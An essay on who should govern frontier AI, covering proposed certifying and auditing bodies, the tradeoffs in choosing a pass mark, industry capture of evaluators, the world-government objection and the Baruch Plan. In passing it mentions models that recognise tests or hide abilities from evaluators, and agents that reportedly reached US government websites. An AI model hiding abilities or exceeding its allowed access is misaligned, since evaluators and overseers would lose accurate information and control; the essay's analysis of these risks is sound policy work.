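The signatories want rules like these "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced", but the rules govern how companies treat evaluators. Evaluators would have much better information, but only the power to advise. An evaluator who found a model dangerous could tell the board and the public but could not stop the release. Several signatories run evaluation organisations that would gain work under these rules, though the ban on other business with the companies would cost some evaluators money.

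*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) comes closer to certification, proposing four levels of assurance that range from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to work even if a company tries to deceive the auditor. A US bill would require CAISI to license private auditors and frontier developers to hire one. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the auditor would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate and recommend changes, but the draft does not appear to require the company to make them.

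The body that 400 scientists requested in October would set standards, and Altman's forum would certify. The body Hassabis wants would come close to having the power to forbid models once they had to pass its tests. Amodei would give that power to a government agency. Bengio's licensing proposal also implies such a power, though the published accounts do not say who would hold it. Kahn reports that in July Bengio responded to Hassabis's plan by calling for "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory rules.

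None of these proposals clearly gives an international expert body the power to ban a model on its own authority, which is what people who fear global expert rule have in mind.

### Where expertise ends

Even a body that only certifies AI models has to choose a pass mark. Suppose, for illustration, that developers submit 20 models, 2 of them unsafe, and that the test catches 90% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average it flags 1.8 of the 2 unsafe models and 1.8 of the 18 safe ones, so half of the models it flags are safe. It also passes about one unsafe model in every five such batches.

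The experts could move the pass mark. The table adds a lenient mark and a strict one, again with invented error rates.

| Pass mark | Unsafe models caught | Unsafe models missed | Safe models wrongly flagged | Share of flagged models that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 70%, wrongly flags 2% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 20% |
| Middle: catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 50% |
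| Strict: catches 99%, wrongly flags 40% | 1.98 | 0.02 | 7.2 | 78% |

Moving from the lenient mark to the middle one catches 0.4 more unsafe models and wrongly flags 1.44 more safe ones, which is 3.6 false alarms for each extra unsafe model caught. Moving from the middle mark to the strict one adds 30 false alarms for each extra unsafe model caught. Anyone who picks the middle mark is therefore judging that stopping one unsafe model is worth holding back 3.6 safe ones, but not 30.

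Skill in testing cannot show whether that is right. Thirty is far too many if "unsafe" means that a model helps with petty fraud, but it may be acceptable if "unsafe" means that a model could help someone start a pandemic. Experts can estimate the harm on each side, including delays to medical research that a blocked model might have sped up. But two people who accept all their estimates can still disagree about how much of one harm to risk to avoid the other, and expertise in machine learning does not give either of them a better claim to decide.

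A second test can make the choice easier. If the body blocked only models that failed two independent tests, each with the middle mark's error rates, 90% of the blocked models would be unsafe. But it would miss 0.38 unsafe models on average instead of 0.2. Two tests of the same model are also rarely independent, because a model that hides an ability in one may well hide it in the other.

The experts' part is also less secure than the table suggests. To measure how many unsafe models a test catches, they need models they already know to be unsafe, and there are few. No one knows how many of the models awaiting testing are unsafe, either. If only 1 in 100 were unsafe, the middle mark would produce about 11 false alarms for every true one. Models that recognise a test make the error rates even less reliable. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers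 do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that moving from single models to groups of agents adds so much variation that "it's a mess". The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier judged the science too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe. More recently, Nguyen and colleagues advised certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one model at one time soon goes out of date.

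Some governments already make the value judgement themselves and leave the technical one to experts. In Britain, the government sets the Bank of England's inflation target, currently 2%, and a committee of experts chooses the interest rate to reach it. A legislature could similarly decide how many false alarms it would accept to stop one dangerous release, and leave the tests to specialists. Few politicians would want to state that number publicly, which may be one reason they find expert bodies useful.

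### Whether the UN's Scientific Panel can stay independent

Experts who only give advice also make value judgements, because they choose what to study. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the Panel's July assessment covered frontier AI and catastrophic risk much more thoroughly than the inequalities and everyday harms of existing systems. This emphasis matches the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. Without doubting those members' integrity, Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel never explained how it ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the membership.

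The Panel's only power comes from being believed by both scientists and governments. Oweke describes how these two needs conflict in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The science loses credibility if governments are too involved, but they may ignore it if they are shut out. Before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

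At the IPCC, governments help to define the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This gives them a stake in the findings, but also a chance to weaken them. Each cycle takes six or seven years, which would be far too slow for AI. When the UN negotiated the AI Panel, developing countries asked for a loose channel for governments to guide it. Rich countries strongly opposed this, and governments settled on a vague resolution, so the Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write their own rules. The co-chairs also take part in a dialogue with the General Assembly up to twice a year, according to a UN transcript of one such session.

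Industry may be a bigger threat to the Panel's independence than governments. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Membership is unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, so members need another source of income. The founding resolution requires them to disclose their interests, but Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations with the report. The Panel named its funders, but gave no amounts or conditions. They are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. Tucker and colleagues say that this is not evidence of capture.

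They also pointed out that the Panel had warned that developers carry out many safety assessments themselves, yet relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them for its own claims about what AI can do. The Panel could hardly have avoided this, since nobody else has much of the data, but it could have explained how it corrected for any bias in these sources.

Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to explain how it reaches conclusions, publish records of its deliberations and print minority views instead of merging them into a consensus. The Panel could do all of this on its own authority. Their other proposals need help from governments and the UN: full declarations of interest with a standing committee to enforce them, pooled funding, and a secretariat separate from the UN's digital technology office, which has its own policies to promote. Oweke writes that governments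 had been unwilling to leave the secretariat to that office.

The Panel can probably stay independent of governments because they have few ways to steer it. Keeping governments' trust will be harder. Better disclosure is unlikely to win over the United States, which objected to the Panel's existence rather than to how much it discloses. Better disclosure could matter a good deal to countries that have no evaluators of their own and will have to decide whose account of frontier AI to believe.

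### Capture by industry

A company can get an expert body to serve its interests even if no one on the body acts dishonestly. FINRA, the American brokers' regulator that Hassabis took as his model, is a discouraging example. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one now and then than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises firms in securities litigation, counted at least 13 that deserved the label, but FINRA applied it to none in the first year.

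AI evaluators depend on companies even more than FINRA does, because the companies can refuse them access. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five business days but was given four, according to NPR. The evaluators' own voluntary standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Control over publication has caused more disagreement. Amodei said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports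 by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack. They planned to spend two days at the company but needed six, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that some of their choices in drafting and redacting the report were influenced by a worry that a harsh one might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after the next incident. Such pressure can influence evaluators even when developers don't pay them.

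Financial ties can also weaken an evaluator's independence. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which also works with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. Nobody has shown that this relationship affected Faculty's judgement, but it seems to conflict with the letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company.

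Companies that capture a regulator can also make its rules too strict, if the burden falls on their competitors. Complicated certification favours companies that already have the lawyers and security teams for it, as Axios notes. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would protect a small company only until it built a model good enough to compete.

One reply from defenders of expert bodies is that companies lobby elected politicians too, so leaving the decisions with ministers does not avoid capture. This is true, and it is a fair answer to anyone who thinks only experts can be captured, but it does not make an expert body less vulnerable to capture.

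The more useful replies concern money and access. Nguyen and colleagues would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but bar industry money from standards writing. Companies would commit both funding and access for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw them after a bad result. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund. This would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they test, though the fund would start through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the balance of power will change only when the law requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be. He is probably right, since every other safeguard depends on companies' consent.

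Conflicts of interest that arise from people's careers are harder to fix. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have encountered those they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. A strict ban on such ties would leave very few evaluators. Nguyen and colleagues would rather create stable careers in evaluation, with conflict-of-interest rules, so that people don't use these jobs as a step toward working at a frontier company.

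The importance of the remaining ties depends on the power the body holds. If a captured adviser plays down a danger, another group can publish a different view, as METR and Redwood did alongside OpenAI's account of the July attack. A captured certifier gives false assurance to everyone who relies on its certificate, and a captured body with the power to forbid could keep its patrons' competitors off the market. These risks are a good reason not to give one organisation all four powers, and to pay for at least the standards with public money.

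## The objection that expert control could become an unaccountable world government

Some critics fear that an international body with the power to forbid AI models could become a world government, meaning a single authority able to make and enforce binding decisions on every state and person. They fear this because such a body might have nobody above it, whereas a government can overrule or abolish a national regulator that an industry has captured. Several people made objections of this sort in 2026, but they did not all object to the same thing, and few of them were talking about experts.

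### Trump and Kratsios on self-government

Trump's objection to a "globalist scheme" and Kratsios's to a "global regulator" apply to any authority above the nation. MeriTalk reports that Kratsios wanted each country's own representatives to make its rules. By that reasoning, he would have to reject a world parliament elected by everyone, but he could accept an American agency staffed entirely by scientists. Trump did not reject all oversight either, and told the General Assembly that AI would need watching closely, according to The Journal.

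Two of Kratsios's other remarks come closer to a fear of unaccountable power. In February he said AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September he told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to MyJoyOnline. "Drift" implies that modest institutions pick up powers that nobody meant to give them. History can help to test this claim about how institutions behave.

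### Altman's warning at Evian

Altman told the G7 leaders in June that AI's real dangers could "become the justification for concentrating power in the hands of the few". He called this threat "more insidious than the technical risks" (Manthorpe, 2026, *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders*, Sky News).

Altman did not say who the few were. Manthorpe took him to mean AI labs with too much control, which fits the rest of the speech. Altman also rejected Amodei's plan for a US-led coalition that would control access to the technology, and said that once guardrails were in place, "we must err toward human liberty". It is very unlikely that he was attacking international bodies in general, because he called for one at the same lunch.

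In September Altman said that no single person, company or country should hold such power, according to Scribner (2026) in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*. He wanted a "narrow middle path" on which neither AI nor a small group of people gained too much control. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) also reports that he linked "doomerism" to a wish for more power and control.

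This warning is awkward coming from Altman. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technologists who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* reports that Elon Musk accused Google DeepMind in 2016 of wanting one mind to rule the world, but now says his own company can be trusted to build superintelligence. Altman's principle is still sound. A danger can be real without being a reason to trust whoever offers protection from it, whether that is OpenAI, the White House or a UN agency.

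### Thiel and the promise of "peace and safety"

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, makes the version of this objection that is closest to an attack on expert control, and he puts it in religious terms. According to Walters (2026), in *Peter Thiel in Aspen*, Thiel has argued that the Antichrist, the deceiver whom Christian tradition expects at the end of the world, could be a world government that seizes power by promising protection from threats such as AI or global warming.

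Thiel and his co-author Sam Wolfe developed the idea in the religious journal *First Things*. They describe a peace-loving leader who talks of safety, ethics and global coordination and uses fear of catastrophe to justify sweeping authority. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, sums up this figure in his own word, "technocrat".

In 2025 lectures quoted in Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), Thiel named the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the "legionnaires of the Antichrist", and said they argue for world government to stop science. Yudkowsky did call for coercion in *Time* magazine in 2023, where he proposed an international ban on large AI training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. But he wanted states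 to agree on this among themselves, which would not require a world government.

Talking Points Memo's *A Spooky Halloween With Peter Thiel and the Antichrist* gives the United Nations and the US Food and Drug Administration as examples of the global regulatory state that Thiel fears. The FDA is an odd example because it is a national agency under an elected president, although many other countries follow its decisions. Thiel seems to object to safety regulation itself. *EA as Antichrist*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes his economic argument that the world should accept more risk from AI, because people fight over limited resources when there is no growth, and AI appears to be the only source of growth in the near future. This argument would apply equally to a strict regulator in a single country.

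Lichtenberg points out that Thiel's villains are the people who want to regulate his investments, and that nobody can debate AI rules in good faith with someone who thinks the rules serve the Antichrist. Both criticisms are fair. But people who reject the theology can still share the underlying worry that frightened people might hand too much power to a body that promises safety, and neither criticism answers it.

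### The argument in five premises

Put together from the critics' remarks, and without the religion, the argument runs as follows:

1. Whoever controls advanced AI holds decisive power.
2. A body that could control AI everywhere would have to be able to coerce every state.
3. No electorate could remove that body.
4. Its powers would grow.
5. Nobody could leave its reach.

The objection is that an expert body in charge of AI could grow into a world government that nobody could vote out. The claim about growth matters because most of the proposed bodies would start out weak.

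### Decisive power and coercion

Trump believes AI brings decisive power. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September. According to Manthorpe, Amodei similarly told the G7 leaders that AI could become the dominant source of nations' economic and military power.

Even if they are right, running a powerful system is very different from being able to forbid one. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can ground aircraft without having an air force. None of the eight proposed AI bodies would own frontier models. Some researchers have suggested an international laboratory that would build them, modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. Such a laboratory would hold the power that Trump and Amodei describe, so the objection applies to it much more strongly than to an inspectorate.

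The power to forbid can still do harm, since a captured regulator could use it to favour one company over its rivals. Evaluators also need access to the models they test, so a corrupt or careless testing body could leak a model that is good at breaking into networks.

The claim that controlling AI everywhere requires coercion is almost true by definition, because if a state refuses to obey, either somebody forces it to or its AI stays uncontrolled. Supporters of an international body sometimes don't address this. A body that cannot coerce the United States or China cannot stop a dangerous project that one of those governments wants to continue.

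However, almost all frontier development takes place in those two countries. If both agreed to the same limits and could check each other's compliance, this ordinary arms agreement would bring most of that development under control without creating a government or giving anyone power over the other 191 members of the UN.

### Dahl on who could remove it

The American political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1999 that international organisations probably could not be democratic, and called them "bureaucratic bargaining systems". In his view, democracy requires citizens to have some control over what their government does. Even in old democracies, few voters follow foreign affairs closely enough to influence them, so leaders mostly decide. An international organisation is one step further from the voter. It also covers more people with more varied interests, who are less willing to accept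 losing a vote to strangers.

Suppose an AI agency had a council like that of the International Civil Aviation Organization, with 36 states and a two-thirds majority required to adopt new standards. If German voters replaced their government because they hated one of the agency's standards, the new government would have one vote on the council. To change the standard, it would need the support of 23 other states, several of which might not hold elections.

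Dahl thought countries could have good reasons to join international organisations, provided they counted the loss of democratic control as a drawback. He was more critical of rule by experts. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) he argued that decisions about nuclear strategy had already passed from citizens to "guardians", Plato's term for rulers with special knowledge. He thought strategists knew more than the public about missiles but had no superior moral knowledge about which risks were worth running. Setting the pass mark for a test of AI models involves the same kind of moral judgement, for which technical experts are no better qualified than the public.

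No electorate could remove an international AI body, but the same is true of the Universal Postal Union, and few people worry about that. The problem becomes serious when the body can also coerce people. Governments acting together can usually restrain an international body by changing its treaty or withholding its money, although that is little reassurance to someone living under a dictatorship.

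### How international bodies gain and lose power

The European Union is the best evidence for Kratsios's "drift". It began with a 1951 treaty that put the coal and steel industries of six countries under a common authority. It now has 27 members and writes their law on AI. But every member had to ratify each new treaty, and Britain was able to leave in 2020.

Other international bodies have gained little power or have lost some. The International Civil Aviation Organization dates from 1947 and still cannot ground a plane. The World Trade Organization's appeals court stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. International bodies seem to gain power when their strongest members want them to, and a strong member that changes its mind can badly weaken them.

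A crisis could change what members want. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments expand in emergencies and afterwards shrink only part of the way back, and Reason finds a similar idea in Thiel's lectures. New Humanist makes a secular version of the point about AI, warning that fear can "harden law into tyranny" when democracies reach for emergency powers. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and kept it for almost two years, and Parliament then wrote several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. After an AI disaster, an international agency that already had inspectors would be the obvious body to give new powers.

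The technology gives a further reason to expect growth, and probably a better one. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued, five years would bring 7.5 halvings:

100,000 chips ÷ 2^7.5 ≈ 550 chips

A model that needs 100,000 chips for a month today would then need about 550. To control the same ability, an agency that began by watching a few dozen huge data centres would have to watch universities and ordinary businesses, even if nobody at the agency wanted more power. It might not have to go that far, because the most capable models would still need the biggest data centres and defences against older models may improve. But anyone who proposes inspecting only large sites should say what happens when smaller sites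 are enough to produce the ability the agency was set up to control.

### Kant and Caplan on having nowhere else to go

States can leave most treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets a member withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. This freedom protects countries from domination by a treaty's institutions, but the country most likely to leave is the one the others most want to keep in.

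Immanuel Kant thought this freedom was worth the risk of war. Although he looked for a way to end war altogether in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he preferred many separate states to a single universal monarchy. He argued that laws lose their force as the territory they cover grows, so a universal state would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. He proposed a league of free states instead, and in 1797 he described it as a voluntary congress that its members could dissolve at any time.

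Kant's conclusion supports critics of world government more than his reasoning does. He expected a world state to fail because it could not enforce its laws at a distance, and in 1795 an order travelled no faster than a horse or a ship. Automated surveillance could remove that weakness, so a modern despotism might not collapse.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century softened or ended mainly because their leaders died and were succeeded by less committed people, who could see that freer countries were doing better. A world government would have no freer country to compare itself with, and new technology might make succession easier to manage. Caplan had surveillance, genetic screening and longer lives in mind, but AI could also help a regime survive, for instance by replacing officials and soldiers who might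 otherwise lose faith in it.

Caplan put rough numbers on the risk that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand:

| If the number of independent countries | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| Does not fall | 0.1% |
| Is unknown (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| Falls to one | 25% |

He admitted that these were guesses, and nobody could check them. He thought a single world state would make lasting tyranny 250 times as likely as it would be if the world kept its present number of countries, but he still thought it more likely than not that a single state would avoid it. He was also writing about a state that ran every part of people's lives, and an AI inspectorate would need taxes, police and probably an army before it resembled one.

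### Which designs the objection reaches

The table checks the claims about coercion, removal, growth and exit against the designs for an AI body. It leaves out the containment body that 400 scientists requested in October, because the published accounts do not show whether any of the four claims is true of it.

| Design | Could it coerce every state? | Whose voters could remove it? | Could it expand its own powers? | Could a country stay out? |
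|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's aviation-style regulator | No | Americans, through their government | No, Congress would have to act | Yes, if its companies gave up American customers |
| Hassabis's standards body | No | Americans, indirectly | Partly, since it writes its own tests | Yes, on the same terms |
| Evian forum, if like the Financial Stability Board | No | Nobody's alone; voters could replace only their own government | No, members act by consensus | Yes |
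| Amodei's coalition | No, but it could deny chips to outsiders | As for the Evian forum | Only if its members agreed | Yes, at the cost of chips |
| Altman's version of the forum | No, but it could withhold models and markets | As for the Evian forum, if governments control it | Possibly, since it judges who complies | Yes, at the cost of access |
| Finnish and Norwegian institution | Only if states gave it that power | As for the Evian forum | Depends on the treaty | Probably |
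| Binding Security Council resolution | All except the five with vetoes, in practice | As for the Evian forum, and most countries have no seat | Yes, by passing another resolution | No |

Only the binding resolution comes close to fitting the whole description of an unaccountable world government, though it would have power over almost everyone except the countries that build frontier AI. The objection could later apply to the institution that Finland and Norway want, depending on what its treaty says about inspectors and penalties.

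The objection does not apply to the American-led designs. The danger they pose to a Kenyan or a Canadian is rule by a foreign government, which could happen without a world government.

### Bostrom's case for global governance

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the main philosophical argument on the other side. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, and Bostrom thinks this may be luck. For example, if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from sand and a microwave oven, cities might not have survived the 1940s.

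His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody will always be willing to cause harm.

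The risk of catastrophe can rise sharply with the number of groups that have access, even if each group is unlikely to cause one. If 1,000 groups each had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If only five developers could cause one, and each had a 1% chance, the figure would be about 5%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the groups act independently.

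Bostrom argues that the world needs a way to make powerful states cooperate when they have an incentive to do something destructive, and preventive policing when almost anybody can cause the disaster. He imagines an extreme form of this policing in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Frontier AI is currently closer to the first case, with few actors, which calls for an agreement among a small number of governments. Cheap training and freely copied models could move it towards the second, where Bostrom's remedy looks much more like what Thiel fears.

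Thiel's description of Bostrom as someone who argues for world government to stop science is therefore inaccurate. Bostrom did not assert that the hypothesis was true. He said that, if true, it would give a reason for stronger policing and global governance, which other reasons might outweigh, and he listed tyranny among the dangers. But his argument exposes a gap in the objection, which counts the risk of creating a global authority and leaves out the risk of needing one and not having it. Caplan's numbers have the same limitation, since they don't cover how many catastrophes a world of separate states would suffer while avoiding tyranny.

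### The Baruch Plan

The United States once proposed an international authority far stronger than any now proposed for AI. In January 1946, the General Assembly's first resolution created a commission on atomic energy. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time, and by the middle of the year it had about nine.

An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with J. Robert Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, produced the first design in March. The committee thought that inspection alone would fail, because governments would still be allowed to run the plants and inspectors would have to catch them misusing them. It therefore wanted an international authority to own or manage the dangerous activities, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and leave safer ones to national governments. If a country seized a plant, everyone would see it and have time to respond. The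 committee did not rely on automatic punishment.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, added punishment for violations. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the control system was working.

Five days later, Andrei Gromyko responded for the Soviet Union by proposing a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require all existing bombs to be destroyed within three months of its taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own law, and the Security Council veto would stay. On 30 December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, and the Soviet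 Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The order of the steps contributed to the failure at least as much as the veto did. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's treaty would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could verify what the Soviets were doing. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945 and had spies inside the American project. He also had reason to expect that the United States and its friends would outvote him in any UN body. Foreign inspectors looked like spies to the Soviet government, and foreign ownership of Soviet plants was hard to reconcile with a state-run economy.

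Acheson thought that Baruch's ban on vetoing punishments gave Moscow a reason to refuse the plan and added little to anyone's safety, because punishing a great power would mean war with or without a vote. That seems right, and it applies to AI as well. Even if a treaty abolished the American and Chinese vetoes over punishment, nobody could force either country to accept a penalty. Clear warning of a violation, which Oppenheimer's group wanted, would be more useful.

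The authority proposed in the Baruch Plan would have been much like a world government in one field. It would have owned the decisive technology, worked inside every country and reported offenders for punishment that no state could block. No voters could have removed it. Both sides in the present argument can cite the plan's failure. The world avoided a powerful and possibly permanent atomic authority and has so far avoided nuclear war, but it also built up about 70,000 nuclear warheads by 1986 and came close to disaster several times, notably over Cuba in 1962.

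In 1946 the leading power cautiously offered to give up its lead under international control, whereas Trump's stated aim in 2026 is to keep the US lead.

### Power in one company or one state

Supporters of a common body can reply that if nobody governs AI internationally, power will not stay evenly spread. It may collect in the company or country that gets furthest ahead, which would be just as hard for the rest of the world to vote out. Guterres told the General Assembly that an "extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a few corporations and individuals was already under way, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. After the Evian lunch, Axios called the AI companies the equivalent of nation-states.

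That comparison goes too far, since the Trump administration had just cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models with a single order. But the companies' systems already reach places where no private firm should be. According to Görgen, OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The most detailed recent estimate suggests that heads of government are the bigger danger. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected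 leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%.

These figures come from personal judgement and a simple model, and nonplus gives wide ranges for them. The company figure is low because any company that tried to seize power would first have to overcome its home government, which would probably notice and could intervene.

A common body could make some of these routes harder. If foreign inspectors worked inside American and Chinese laboratories, a president or party leader would find it more difficult to use a frontier model for personal ends without other governments noticing. The leader could expel the inspectors, but doing so would warn those governments.

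Critics can reply that this only changes the target for a faction that wants to rule the world. Such a faction would have to capture one institution instead of defeating several rivals. Companies are fairly easy to restrain because governments are more powerful than they are, but no government would be more powerful than a world authority. Many of the people appointing the authority's leaders would also be heads of government, the group that nonplus worries about most.

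Thiel's own alternative has the same problem, because a country strong enough to prevent a world government by force would be strong enough to become one. He hopes that the United States will act as the *katechon*, a biblical term for the force that holds back the Antichrist. But according to The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror*, he concedes that anything too weak to become the Antichrist is probably not much good at restraining it, and he calls America the natural candidate for both roles.

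The critics' reply is convincing against an authority that owned the most advanced models or could command troops. It is much weaker against an inspectorate whose member states kept their own laboratories, armies and budgets, because together those states would still be stronger than the inspectorate. Such a body could expose a dangerous project in the United States or China, but it would have to rely on other governments to stop the project, and they might be too afraid of that country, or too dependent on it, to try.

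## Ways to make an international AI body answer to the public

Even an inspectorate weaker than its member states could misuse its position, and voters could not directly remove its head. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) looks for substitutes for voting. It defines accountability as a right to hold someone to a standard, judge whether they met it, and punish them if they did not.

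### Who answers to whom

Suppose an international body orders the developer of Kestrel, an imaginary AI system, to stop training it. The body's director would have to explain the order, perhaps to member governments, a court or the public. They might ask whether the treaty allowed the order, or whether the test results justified it. If the answer was no, they might cancel the order, make the body pay compensation or dismiss the director. The director is accountable to them only if she has to explain the order and they can both question it and impose consequences.

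The hardest question to settle is whom an international AI body should answer to. Grant and Keohane describe two models. Under the delegation model, a body answers to those who gave it power, which for a treaty body means governments. Under the participation model, it answers to the people its decisions affect. National elections satisfy both, because the voters who grant the power also live with the results, but internationally the two groups differ. The World Bank, for example, exists to help poor people but answers mainly to the governments that fund it, and its chief economist, Joseph Stiglitz, had to leave after antagonising the US government.

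A world election would not easily solve this, because there is hardly a world public to hold it. Grant and Keohane cite a survey of 70 countries in the 1990s in which only 15% of people identified mainly with their continent or the world. Keohane, in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, had listed eight mechanisms of accountability. The later list has seven, without elections:

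- Superiors can dismiss their subordinates.
- Member states can supervise a body and replace its head.
- Funders can withhold money.
- Courts can rule that officials broke the law.
- Investors and customers can go elsewhere.
- Similar organisations can refuse to cooperate.
- Bad publicity can damage a reputation.

Grant and Keohane concluded that bodies like the World Bank are generally more accountable than companies or undemocratic states, because governments supervise and fund them. This partly counters Robert Dahl's pessimism about international organisations, although these bodies answer mostly to powerful governments. AI is also a harder case than their examples, because none of the bodies they studied could order a company to stop work that the company's own government thought decisive for national power.

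The Standards Authority for Frontier AI that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up would be less accountable to the public than most treaty bodies. Austin points out that its model, FINRA, works only because the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. The companies' version has no public regulator above it, so the companies would answer mostly to one another.

### A narrow mandate, an end date and a way out

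A treaty can limit an international body by listing its powers, which gives a court a standard for judging whether the body has exceeded them. An AI treaty might let inspectors examine large training runs and order a pause if they found a risk of biological weapons or loss of control, but give them no authority over speech, jobs or taxes.

Written purposes can change, however. The World Bank's founders wanted it to help with reconstruction after the Second World War and to promote trade and investment, and their articles mentioned poor countries only in a subordinate clause. The Bank later made reducing poverty its main goal. Few people would call that an abuse, but it shows that a written purpose offers little protection once the leading members prefer another one. A mandate can also be too narrow. A treaty that covered only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have excluded most of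 the Claude models released in 2026. It would be safer for the treaty to specify which dangers the body addresses and what powers it has, and to let the body adjust technical thresholds unless a majority of members objected.

Members could also set an end date, after which the body loses its powers unless they renew them. Supporters would then have to win a vote to keep the body's powers, rather than opponents having to win one to remove them. The Security Council put no end date on its 1990 sanctions against Iraq, so the United States and Britain could use their vetoes to keep the sanctions in place through the decade, even as other members turned against them. When there is an end date, a veto can block renewal. In 2015 the Council created a team to find out who was using chemical weapons in Syria. In October 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack that had killed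 more than 80 people. Russia, Syria's ally, repeatedly vetoed the team's renewal that autumn, and it shut down in November.

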